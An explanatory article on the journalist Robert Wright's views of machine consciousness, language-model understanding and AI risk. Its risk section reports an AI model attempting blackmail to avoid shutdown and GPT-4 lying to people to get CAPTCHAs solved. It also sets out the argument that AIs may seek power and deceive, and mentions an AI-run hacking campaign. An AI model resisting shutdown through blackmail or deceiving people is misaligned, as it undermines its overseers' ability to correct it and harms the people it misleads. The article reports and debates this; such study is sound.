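# Robert Wright on Machine Minds and AI Risk

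## The 1996 Time cover story: can machines think?

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who has spent about four decades explaining science, religion and world politics to general readers, at publications including *The New Republic*, *Time* and *The Atlantic*. His books include *The Moral Animal* (1994), on evolutionary psychology, *Nonzero* (1999), on the direction of human history, *The Evolution of God* (2009) and *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017). He founded Bloggingheads.tv, an early site for video interviews, and now publishes the NonZero newsletter and podcast. *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI that goes far beyond* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he now regards AI as a turning point for civilisation and the American race with China to build it as a grave mistake. Wright makes that case at length in his sixth book, *The God Test* (June 2026). In March 1996,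 however, when he wrote a *Time* cover story on thinking machines, he was interested in whether a machine could have an inner life.

### Non-zero-sum games and cognitive empathy

Two ideas from Wright's other work recur whenever he writes about AI. The older one comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis or chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both sides can win or both can lose. Wright (2001), in *The Storm Before the Calm*, the introduction to *Nonzero*, gave the Apollo 13 astronauts as the pure case, because either all three men in the stranded spacecraft would get home or none would.

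He then used the distinction to explain history. A new technology, such as the telegraph, lets people who had no dealings with each other gain by cooperating. To get those gains, they build the necessary social structures, and societies grow larger and more interdependent. Then another technology arrives and the process repeats. Wright admitted that the strong often exploit the weak along the way, and claimed only that mutual benefit outweighs exploitation over the long run. He used "destiny" to mean a very likely outcome, with catastrophe as the main alternative. He also wrote that the species faced "a kind of test" of its political and moral imagination, a phrase he reused in a new context 26 years later.

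The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in *Slate* in 2000 that global cooperation would level off once its pleasures no longer outweighed the pleasure of having more than one's neighbours. The objection has some force, because a technology can make cooperation beneficial without making rivals want it or even notice the option.

Wright's answer to the noticing part is cognitive empathy, which means understanding how another person or government sees a situation without necessarily sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. Wright (2022), in *Understanding a Putin or a Hitler*, illustrated it with the Munich meeting of 1938, the standard example of the folly of appeasement. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrongly thought Hitler wanted only the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. Understanding Hitler better would have given him reason to refuse the concession, so cognitive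 empathy can support firmness as easily as compromise. Wright conceded that understanding someone sometimes leads to sympathy, which is why readers bristle when he applies the term to Vladimir Putin.

### The match and the article

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played six games in Philadelphia against Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer made of 32 linked machines. *Chess Master Beats Computer* (1996), in Maclean's, reported that Kasparov lost the first game in 37 moves, the first time a computer had beaten a world champion in regulation play. He won the next day, drew twice, and won the last two games, for a score of 4–2. Maclean's called this a resounding victory, while Wright, a month later, called it a narrow escape. The score supports the magazine's description, though the loss in the first game was unprecedented.

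In *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Wright recalled writing the cover story "when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov". Deep Blue did not win a match until the rematch, on 11 May 1997, by two games to one with three draws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). The mistake is easy to make, and Kasparov likes to point out that "nobody remembers" the match he won, as Fortune (2018) reported. But it changes how the article reads, because Wright was writing while the human champion was still ahead, not reacting to his defeat.

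*Can Machines Think?* (Wright, 1996) opened with Kasparov's remark that he was playing to "help defend our dignity". Wright joked that most people play chess too badly for their dignity to depend on it, but he took the underlying worry seriously. Copernicus had moved humanity from the centre of the universe, and Darwin had made it one more animal. Now machines that nobody credited with souls were doing human work, from secretarial jobs to financial analysis, which made it more plausible that people were soulless machines too. But Wright reported that many philosophers found consciousness stranger the more they thought about computers.

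He got there through the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether an interrogator can tell its typed answers from a person's. Wright noted, as popular accounts tend not to, that Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and offered the test as a replacement. Turing also expected that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. With four years to go, Wright reported that no machine had consistently passed. A few had fooled their interrogators, but the transcripts showed that the questioning had been feeble, and he wondered whether the test measured the machine's thinking or the human's.

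Chess has fixed rules and a finite number of options, so a computer could trouble the world champion through sheer search and still fail at small talk. Time's *Kasparov*, an earlier piece on the match, put Deep Blue's peak at about 200 million positions a second, against two or perhaps three for Kasparov. There is no list of legal moves to search when making small talk, getting a joke or recognising a face. Wright wrote that it had become dogma among AI researchers that the "simple" things were the hardest, and that Marvin Minsky of MIT considered common sense the hardest of all.

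Wright noticed that machines were getting better at recognizing faces, and that this progress came from parallel computers, which spread their work around somewhat as a brain does. This is as close as he came to discussing neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training rather than by hand. He never used the term, although he had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, their leading advocate, in 1983.

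Nobody doubted that Deep Blue played superb chess, but many people still denied that it thought. Wright predicted that the debate would also rage on after a machine passed the Turing test. Some doubters disliked Deep Blue's brute-force method, but he saw that a more humanlike method would not satisfy everyone either. Even if a program recognised a face by the same steps as a brain, one could still ask whether it had the experience of recognising a face. That is a question about consciousness, or whether there is something it is like to be a particular creature or machine. The rest of the article is about this subjective experience, and it discusses behaviour mainly to show how little behaviour reveals about it.

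### Dennett, Chalmers, McGinn and a robot's hand

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, held that the mind is the brain itself, and that the brain does not give off consciousness the way an engine gives off steam. He expected that as engineers built machines that processed data more and more as people do, it would become clear that people are machines too and that no deep mystery remains.

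Wright summarized Dennett's position in a few lines. Dennett (1996), *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to David Chalmers, gives the reasoning. Dennett imagined a vitalist, someone who believes in a special life force, telling biologists that they had explained reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair but not life itself. The vitalist has failed to see that being alive consists of those things. Dennett thought that consciousness, likewise, leaves nothing to explain beyond what it does, such as the way a memory moves a person to tears or a worry spoils concentration. Wright quoted his phrase "a major misdirector of attention" as a judgement on Chalmers's argument in general, but Dennett was referring specifically to Chalmers's division of the subject into easy problems and a hard one.

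Chalmers (1995) had drawn that distinction in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. The easy problems are to explain functions, such as how a brain tells stimuli apart, directs attention, and reports its own states. They may take a century or two to solve, but scientists solve each one by finding the mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of these functions. Chalmers answered the comparison with vitalism by arguing that vitalists doubted physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, so their doubt lapsed once biologists found the mechanisms. His own doubt concerns what remains after every function has been explained. The two men disagreed about whether anything does remain, and each accused the other of assuming the answer.

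Wright's best illustration for lay readers was Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was building with Dennett's help. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, Dennett complained that arguments about conscious robots had only ever dealt with what is possible in principle, and Cog was meant to add some facts. Henderson (2001) quotes a passage in which Dennett says the design included heat sensors and patches of membrane "skin" that would set off alarms on contact.

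If Cog's hand touches something hot enough to damage it, the skin sends data to the robot's computer, which classes the object as harmful and sends back an instruction to pull the arm away. A person who touches a hot stove goes through much the same sequence, with nerves in place of wires. Dennett thought a machine like this helps explain people. Chalmers pointed out that the person also feels pain. An engineer can explain every movement of Cog's arm without mentioning pain, so pain seems to have no function. Why, then, do people feel it? Neither philosopher ruled out that Cog feels something too, but that would not solve the puzzle, because the engineer's explanation is complete either way.

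Chalmers called this the "extraness" of consciousness. God, he told Wright, could apparently have made a world identical to this one atom for atom and left consciousness out. (He was using "God" as shorthand for whatever is responsible for the universe.)

Cog's reflex is weak evidence that pain is superfluous, because a burn does far more to a person than move an arm. It seizes their attention, upsets them for hours and leaves a memory that changes how they behave near stoves. Dennett would count all of these effects as part of the pain, and a robot reflex has almost none of them. Chalmers can reply that a better robot would have them too, and that one could ask the same question about it. Cog never settled the matter. Bryson (2006), a former graduate student on the project, noted in *The attentional spotlight* that the team had not fully achieved its aim of testing Dennett's theory of consciousness.

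Colin McGinn of Rutgers University agreed with Chalmers that there was a mystery and doubted that anyone would ever solve it. He told Wright that people trying to understand how matter produces experience are like slugs attempting Freudian psychoanalysis, in that they lack the concepts. He still presumed that a physical explanation exists. McGinn (1989) had blamed the problem on inadequate human conceptions of both the brain and consciousness, and added that anyone who fully knew the nature of both would already have the solution.

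His question was how the brain turns "the water into wine", and Wright applied it to pandemonium, another of Dennett's favourite models. In pandemonium, the brain unconsciously generates rival guesses about the world, such as a baby crying and a cat meowing, and only the guess that best fits the data reaches consciousness. The model runs on a computer and may well describe how brains select information, but it does not explain how the winning data become the heard sound of a baby. Dennett answered that if the mind is the brain, the wine is water, and there is no conversion to explain.

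Chalmers was more hopeful than McGinn. He suggested that experience might be a basic property of the universe, like mass or space, and that information might have both a physical and an experiential side. On that view, both Cog and a thermostat could be conscious. Dennett objected that physicists accept a new basic property only when independent evidence requires it, and that Chalmers had offered none beyond the conviction that experience exists.

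### What Wright believed, and what he left out

Most of this is reporting, and Wright gave his own view only a few times. He called himself a layperson who had trouble seeing the difference between saying that consciousness does not exist and saying that it is nothing more than the brain, and he asked what it could mean to say that feelings *are* the brain. He plainly leaned toward seeing consciousness as a mystery, but he did not say which side was right. He wrote that none of this made Dennett wrong, and that the two camps often could not even understand each other.

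Three years later, in *Nonzero*, Wright argued in his own voice that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. The blog post *Non-Crazy Questions (VI)* (2005) quotes the argument. His claim goes further than Chalmers, who had written in 1995 that experience might turn out to have a function. Chalmers later objected, in *Reviews and such for The Conscious Mind*, to reviewers who said he embraced the view that consciousness is causally irrelevant. Wright also thought the existence of consciousness made it reasonable to ask whether there is a God, since a world of unfeeling zombies would contain no right or wrong. In 2016 he recorded a conversation with Chalmers on what consciousness is for, which he has since reissued as *Golden Oldie*.

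Wright's 1996 article mentioned jobs and dignity but not danger. He wrote nothing about machines escaping human control, people misusing them, or governments competing to build them. By contrast, *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on a match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, raised the possibility that superhuman machines might one day enslave people. Wright came near the subject once, when he wrote that philosophers were taking seriously the prospect of "a new species of sentient life". But he treated that prospect as a theological matter, following it with Turing's remark that the builders of thinking machines would only be providing mansions for souls that God creates.

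### The article's claims today

The list of "simple" tasks that are hard for machines is out of date. People now unlock their phones with face recognition. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a direct test of small talk. Interrogators typed to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The test included two large language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Each played in two versions, one instructed to pose as a shy young person who uses slang. For comparison, the researchers added GPT-4o, an older language model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.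 A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen as the human half the time.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

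Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times in four. Their most common strategy, used in 61% of games, was small talk, which Wright had chosen to show what computers could not do. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The games lasted five minutes, the length Turing suggested, though a longer conversation might be harder to fake.

ELIZA's results also give some support to Wright's suspicion that the test partly measures the humans. ELIZA has essentially no understanding, yet it won 23% of its games, in several cases because the interrogator thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. However, the judges' gullibility cannot explain GPT-4.5's success, since it faced the same pool of judges and had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

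His prediction that passing the Turing test would not end the argument has held up best. Jones and Bergen treat the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than proof of intelligence, and want other kinds of evidence alongside it. Their result has even less bearing on consciousness, as Chalmers's point about Cog explains, because a transcript records behaviour and both camps already agreed that a machine might one day behave like a person. The continuing disagreement does not prove Chalmers right, since people can keep disagreeing about a problem that someone has solved. But Dennett had expected his view to look more and more obvious as machines got cleverer, and Wright, who now talks to such machines regularly, still maintained in 2026 that nobody can test from outside whether anything is conscious.

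## Do language models understand? What changed Wright's mind

Wright has become much more confident about a related question, whether a machine can understand what it reads. He thinks today's language models do, at least in part. He came to that view in 2023, after noticing a mistake he had made forty years earlier.

### The 1983 interview

In 1983 Wright telephoned Geoffrey Hinton, then an obscure computer scientist, while researching an article on AI for *The Wilson Quarterly*. The article, published in the Winter 1984 issue, described two approaches. Most researchers worked "top down", writing programs that reasoned by manipulating symbols according to rules. Hinton belonged to a minority who worked "bottom up", with neural networks. In *The God Test* (2026), Wright recalls only one substantive claim from the call, that neural networks would prove their worth as chips got better and cheaper.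 He admitted in *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power* that when he reread the article in 2023, he found he had not mentioned Hinton.

His example of a neural network came from Jerome Feldman, then at the University of Rochester. In Feldman's model of the sentence "John threw a ball for charity", "throw" in the sense of *hurl* had one node, or processing unit, and "throw" in the sense of *host* had another. The *hurl* node was connected to "ball" the sphere, and the *host* node to "ball" the dance, so the two readings were tied at first. "Charity" broke the tie because it was connected to the dance but not the sphere.

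Wright assumed that somebody who knew English would have to set up those nodes and connections. In 2023 he said he might have misunderstood Feldman's model, though in *The God Test* he makes the point without that caveat. He says most people in AI shared the assumption, and that it implied slow progress because people would have to enter every meaning by hand.

### How prediction produces meaning

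A large language model represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers. Nobody enters the word's meaning, and the numbers start out arbitrary. The model reads some text, predicts the next word, compares the prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts its numbers to make that word more likely next time. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

This invented example uses two numbers per word instead of the thousands that real models use. "Throw" starts at (1, 1), while "party" and "ball" both start at (0, 0), so the program initially treats them as the same word. Only two words can come next, "guests" at (0, 1) and "catcher" at (1, 0).

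1. The program reads "throw a party for the" and adds the vectors for "throw" and "party", which gives (1, 1).
2. It scores each candidate by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Both candidates score 1.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.72) to each score and dividing by the total. Each candidate gets 50%.
4. The text continues with "guests". The program moves "party" toward "guests" and away from "catcher", by a step equal to the probability it gave to "catcher".

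| | "party" | "throw" + "party" | Probability of "guests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 50% |
| After one correction | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 73% |
| After two corrections | (−0.77, 0.77) | (0.23, 1.77) | 82% |

Sentences like "throw a ball to the catcher" move "ball" the opposite way, to (0.77, −0.77). "Throw" stays at (1, 1) because the two kinds of sentence push it equally in opposite directions. It is still ambiguous on its own, and the word that follows determines its meaning. If "banquet" also tends to come before "guests", its numbers will end up close to those of "party", even though nobody programmed in a connection between the two words.

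In a real model, the candidates' vectors change too, and every word in the vocabulary is a candidate. A design called the transformer replaces the simple addition in step 1 with a calculation of how much each earlier word should count.

Hinton had shown the principle on a tiny scale in 1986. He gave a network of 90 artificial neurons information from family trees and set it tasks about who was related to whom. Nobody told it that nieces, daughters and sisters differ from nephews, sons and brothers, but Hinton could see from its activity that it had learned to separate them by gender.

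Wright goes further, writing that the machines "discovered" that words have meaning. A review on the blog Finite Ape, titled *The God Test* like the book, objects that researchers planned this. Linguists were proposing in the 1950s that the words found around a word reveal its meaning, and later researchers built programs to extract vectors from that evidence. The reviewer is right about the history, and Wright acknowledges that people invented the vectors and the transformer. But the reviewer also agrees that nobody chose the numbers by hand, which is the point Wright got wrong in 1983.

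### A humiliated student

In 2023 Wright was under contract for a book on cognitive empathy, according to Lichtenberg, and he tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on the subject. He described a teacher telling a student, in front of the class, that there may have been worse answers but none came to mind. Then he asked how a classmate who was attracted to that student's girlfriend would feel.

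According to Lichtenberg, the model's answer was one word, "schadenfreude". The transcript Wright published at the time lists five possibilities: schadenfreude, opportunism, sympathy, indifference and anxiety. The explanation given for schadenfreude was that the humiliation might lower the other student's standing or make the girlfriend reconsider.

Wright could not see how a program could do this without something like concepts. Soon afterwards, a *New York Times* story about Hinton's departure from Google led Wright back to his own 1984 article, and then to a lecture Hinton had given in 2018. In the lecture, Hinton said that a thought is "an activity pattern in a big bunch of neurons", and that a translation program will give "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" similar vectors and "although" a very different one. He added that the program has plenty of linguistic knowledge, but "it wasn't put in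 by people".

Wright made up the story himself, so it is hard to believe that GPT-4 was looking up a stored reply when it answered schadenfreude. But the answer doesn't show much more than that. His question already contained the attraction and the humiliation, and many novels have characters who enjoy a rival's embarrassment. GPT-4's five guesses also ranged from pleasure to sympathy to indifference, which would cover nearly anything the classmate might feel, and Wright had not decided beforehand what would count as a wrong answer.

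A reader commenting on the NonZero Newsletter post ran a one-off test with the opposite result. Asked to count the nouns and verbs in a short sentence, ChatGPT found six nouns and one verb, and the newer GPT-4 found nine nouns, including "how" and "in". Wright replied that his claim was about what happens inside the model when it succeeds, which in his experience was about 98% of the time. That is a reasonable reply, but it means neither anecdote can settle the matter.

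Systematic tests are better evidence. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, an extract from the book, Wright cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave language models standard questions on theory of mind, another name for cognitive empathy. In a typical question, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, another person moves it, and the model has to say where the first person will look. GPT-3, from 2020, got 40% of the questions right, and GPT-4 got 95%. The improvement is large, but such puzzles have been in print for decades, so a model may have learned the pattern without being able to follow people's beliefs in messier situations.

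Jones and Bergen's Turing test had the controls that Wright's chat lacked, but passing for a person is not quite the same as tracking what the judges believe.

### Is training a kind of evolution?

The lecture also gave Wright the central idea of the early chapters of *The God Test*. AI's founders expected to describe human thinking precisely and then build machines that did it. In Wright's view, people have instead built "machines that invent machines that think".

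Wright considers "learning" too modest a word for what happens in training. Children pick up a language quickly because natural selection has equipped their brains for it, including with some way of representing what words mean. A language model starts without that equipment and acquires it along with English in the same few months. Wright argues that training therefore compresses a long stretch of evolution as well as a childhood. His other example is vision, where some neurons in the brain respond to edges at particular angles, and networks trained on images develop filters that do the same job.

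In Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain*, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy praised Wright's gift for the big picture and approvingly quoted the line about inventing machines. But he found it "particularly confusing" that Wright calls the changes in a network's connections *mutations*.

The worked example above shows why the word misleads. Mutations happen whether or not they help, and selection then keeps the useful ones. The program used its error to calculate which way to move the numbers for "party", rather than trying random values and keeping the best. The Finite Ape reviewer makes the same objection and says that Wright's version is closer to Lamarck, who thought giraffes got long necks by stretching, than to Darwin. Wright has conceded elsewhere that the changes "aren't entirely random", but that still understates how directed they are.

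The vision example is also weaker than it looks. The reviewer points out that engineers modelled image-recognition networks on what biologists had found in the visual cortex, so their similarity is less surprising.

Training does produce structures that no engineer specified, and some of them do jobs that brains also do. Wright infers that networks can in principle reproduce any mental machinery, given the right data. The evidence for that prediction has to come from what networks have done so far, because the comparison with evolution adds none.

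### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that no program could understand anything is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker.

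In the thought experiment, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his narrow conclusion, that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding. In Searle's terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (a connection between the symbols and what they stand for).

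In *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, Wright declares the argument dead. He says the rulebook contains only rules for turning some shapes into others, whereas a language model places words on a map according to their meaning and uses the map to compose its answer. He anticipates the objection that such a map relates words only to other words, never to real apples. But many models now handle images as well as text, so someone can point a phone at an apple and the model will name it and suggest desserts.

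Searle had already considered something like this in 1980, when critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a television camera. He answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man inside would not know that some of them came from a picture. A photograph likewise reaches a language model as numbers. Wright's essay does not discuss this answer, which is the best reply available to Searle's defenders.

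A similar reply applies to the map of meanings. Suppose Searle had a printout of all of a model's numbers and did the arithmetic by hand. The map would then be in the room, and he still would not know a word of Chinese. To claim there is understanding here, Wright has to attribute it to the whole system rather than to the man. Critics made the same argument in 1980, and Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

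Wright's side can reasonably answer that the eye sends the brain only nerve impulses. If numbers from a camera cannot connect a word to an apple, it is hard to see how nerve impulses can. Searle held that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he never identified them.

So language models have made the argument less persuasive, but they have not refuted it. In *We Are All Living in Searle's Chinese Room*, Mishra (2025) thinks they vindicate Searle, and that working by probabilities instead of fixed rules makes no difference. He is right about probabilities, since the man in the room could roll dice, but the learned map does make a difference. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues, more cautiously than Wright, that the thought experiment is persuasive because it pictures a static rulebook, and is less persuasive when the system learns.

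Much depends on Wright's definition, which counts a system as understanding if it processes information with structures that do the same job as the ones human brains use to understand. Ted Farris, a reader commenting on Wright's 2024 conversation with Nathan Labenz, objected that by this standard a car understands that its driver isn't wearing a seat belt. The definition excludes the car, because a seat-belt alarm has nothing resembling a map of meanings. But it leaves open how much of the brain's machinery a system needs. Wright claims only that models have "key elements" of understanding, and he mentions one that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son.

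### The debate with Bender and Hanna

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute wrote *The AI Con* (2025). They debated Wright on his podcast in January 2026, in an episode called *The Case Against AI*, which covered the Chinese Room and whether models understand anything.

Bender's case comes from linguistics and does not depend on Searle. Language pairs form, such as sounds or letters, with meaning. As Bender (2026) summarises it, a language model trains on predicting strings of text, so it gets only form. Children, by contrast, learn language from people in shared situations. Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the argument in 2020 with a thought experiment in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns to predict their messages well enough to impersonate one of them.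 But when the other asks how to fight off an angry bear with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

A year later Bender and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot". By their definition, quoted in the newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us, a language model stitches together bits of language according to probability, "without any reference to meaning".

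Wright thinks the phrase accurately describes how models train but not what they end up with. The octopus story also includes a prediction that a system with access only to form will fail when somebody describes a new situation. GPT-4 did reasonably well with Wright's classroom scenario, and models can now train on images too. Bender can reply, as Searle did about the camera, that an image file is only more form. But if every possible input counts as form, no performance could count against the argument. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* sensibly concludes that the parrot critique holds on some readings but not others, and that the dispute continues because nobody defined it clearly.

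The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the debate in a June 2026 interview with Wright, *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning*. As he remembered it, Wright kept listing things AI can do and his guests kept answering that it was useless. If that is a fair summary, the guests defended the weaker of their two positions. Wright pointed out in the same interview that AI systems have proved theorems no human had managed to prove. Their other position, Bender's claim about form and meaning, could be true even if AI is very useful.

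### Setting consciousness aside

Wright calls himself agnostic about whether language models feel anything, and he deliberately keeps that question separate from whether they understand. He told Rozenshtein that consciousness is unlike everything else people study because only the one who has it can observe it. He says anyone may define understanding so that it requires consciousness, but then there is no point in asking whether AI understands, because nobody can find out. He adds that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, although Searle later recalled the argument as being partly about it.

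In 1996, Wright was interested in what machines could do mainly as a way into the dispute between Chalmers and Dennett. Now their abilities are his chief interest. If a program can work out what a person is thinking, it can help or manipulate that person whether or not it has an inner life.

Wright may have changed his mind about one claim in *Nonzero*, that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. The Finite Ape reviewer reads the appendix to *The God Test* as saying that this was true for most of history but stopped being true once people began to talk about their feelings. Even if consciousness does affect what people say, a language model's talk about its feelings isn't evidence that it has any, because it learns from text by people who constantly describe theirs and would produce such talk either way.

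Rozenshtein objected that the possibility of conscious AI is too important for the book to drop. Wright agreed that it matters, because if there is something it is like to be an AI, then how people treat it matters. He did not rule out that some AI is already conscious, and suggested that consciousness might come with any intelligence that pursues goals. He was 99.99% confident that his wife is conscious and 98% confident that his dog is, but gave no figure for AI. He advised being nice to AI to be on the safe side, though he admitted he had lost his temper with Claude.

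## The dangers Wright sees and the case for slowing down

Wright was worried about AI before he worked out what he had got wrong in 1983. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he referred in *Earthling* to "this newsletter's anxiety about possible downsides of AI" (Wright, 2023). He had already published an essay called "Ok, it's time to freak out about AI".

Wright was slower to worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity against its will. In 2010 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had once looked forward to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) but was coming to think it would destroy humanity. Wright asked him why an AI would seek power at all, since people want it because of their evolutionary history. In 2026 Wright recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that he had been "kind of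 dismissive". His subscribers can check this against the recording, which he reissued in April 2023 as *AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*.

Even after Wright became anxious about AI, AI takeover was not his main concern. In June 2023, he told readers of *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War II* that they didn't have to believe the most catastrophic scenarios to be alarmed, and asked them to think about social disruption instead (Wright, 2023). By 2026, he said he "used to be dismissive" of takeover but could no longer rule it out.

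### How likely he thinks each danger is

Wright is surest about social disruption. He expects AI to unsettle jobs, families, friendships, romance and national security at roughly the same time. People who lose their jobs may find new ones, but he thinks it will be a jolt if many of them have to look at once.

He most fears the political consequences of this. In *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, he explained the steps to Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity. Rapid change makes society chaotic, and frightened people turn to strongmen, as Germans did between the world wars. AI then gives the strongman better tools for staying in power. Wright called it "disturbingly likely" that life would be dystopian within about eight years.

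The second danger is misuse. AI might help somebody make a virus far deadlier than the one that caused COVID, or build a hacking program that copies itself from one data centre to the next. Wright says such misuse is now clearly possible, but less likely than the disruption to jobs. Scialabba (2026), reviewing the book for UnHerd, points out that it would be harder to detect than building a nuclear bomb because it wouldn't require a large industrial plant.

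Wright finds takeover the hardest danger to assess. He put the chance of human extinction within a century at closer to 5% than to zero. He wished he could put the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe in that period below 50%, but wasn't sure he could. Shapira objected that 19-to-1 odds of survival made the test sound easy. Wright answered that things could go horribly without everybody dying, and that something worse than the Second World War was a real prospect within 25 years.

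These numbers are guesses. Wright gave no calculation for them, and he warned Shapira that his answer might differ from the one he gave on an earlier visit. But they explain why he is so alarmed even though he thinks extinction is unlikely.

In his interview with Wright, Rozenshtein observed that *The God Test* seems much more concerned with AI going rogue than with people misusing it. Wright agreed, and said he had given the risks of rogue AI more space partly because they take "more persuading". Few readers need as much persuading that AI could take their jobs.

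The argument starts with Yudkowsky's answer to the question Wright asked in 2010. An AI doesn't need an evolved appetite for power to seek it, because in pursuing almost any ambitious goal it may discover that gaining power and deceiving people help. Wright supports this with cases of AI misbehaviour, two of which Publishers Weekly listed in its review. Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, and GPT-4 persuaded people online that it was not a robot so they would solve CAPTCHAs for it.

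The Finite Ape reviewer doubts that the GPT-4 case shows much, because the researchers built the set-up and prompted the model to reason aloud, and a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what produced its behaviour. That is a good reason not to read a motive into the transcript, but the model still told a lie that served its task, which is the part Wright's argument depends on. Neither case comes close to showing that an AI could seize power, and Wright says only that he cannot find a way to refute the possibility.

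### Four predictions from 2023

In the June 2023 article, Wright wrote that AI was "pretty much guaranteed" to cause big waves of unemployment, help partisans stoke conflict online, give malicious hackers more potent tools, and give new tools to "mind hackers", his name for people who draw the vulnerable into dark worlds. Only the first is a prediction about harm itself, since the other three are about tools and could come true without anyone being much worse off.

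**Unemployment.** Wright expects employers to replace people with AI even if it makes mistakes, because people make them too and AI is cheaper. He told Lichtenberg about a confusing medical report he received after cancer treatment. Claude worked out that the radiologist had left the "no" out of "no abnormalities found".

So far there has been no big wave of job losses. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

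The two findings cover different countries, and one measures employment while the other measures hiring, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. AI may well be making it harder for some young people to start a career. That would be a serious problem, but it falls far short of what Wright said was guaranteed.

The prediction about hackers has held up best. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The AI did most of the work. Five months later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser, and held back its general release for that reason.

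AI tools that could worsen partisan conflict already exist. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write campaign statements that simulated voters would prefer. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. But the voters were also language models, so the experiment cannot show that AI has made real politics angrier.

Chatbots may also calm tribal feeling. Peter McCluskey, in his *Book review* of Wright's book on the Bayesian Investor blog, thinks AI companies have had good reasons to make chatbots that do this, and that regular users are coming to trust them as a source outside the tribes. Even if he is right, the effect is limited because few people ask chatbots about politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn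 about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms.

**Manipulating the vulnerable.** Wright was right that AI could endanger vulnerable people, but the main allegations so far concern a company's product talking to its customers, not the mind hackers he predicted. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. The complaints say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. These allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

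### Would customers choose a deceptive AI?

That possibility fits better with Wright's later argument, which is the most original part of his case. Much safety research is about whether engineers can make an AI that is honest and does what people intend, a goal researchers call alignment. Wright asks whether anybody would buy such an AI. "Evolution asks not what traits are possible, but what traits get selected," he writes in *The God Test*, and he doubts that alignment researchers will do the selecting. Companies compete for customers, so they train their models to have whatever traits customers like.

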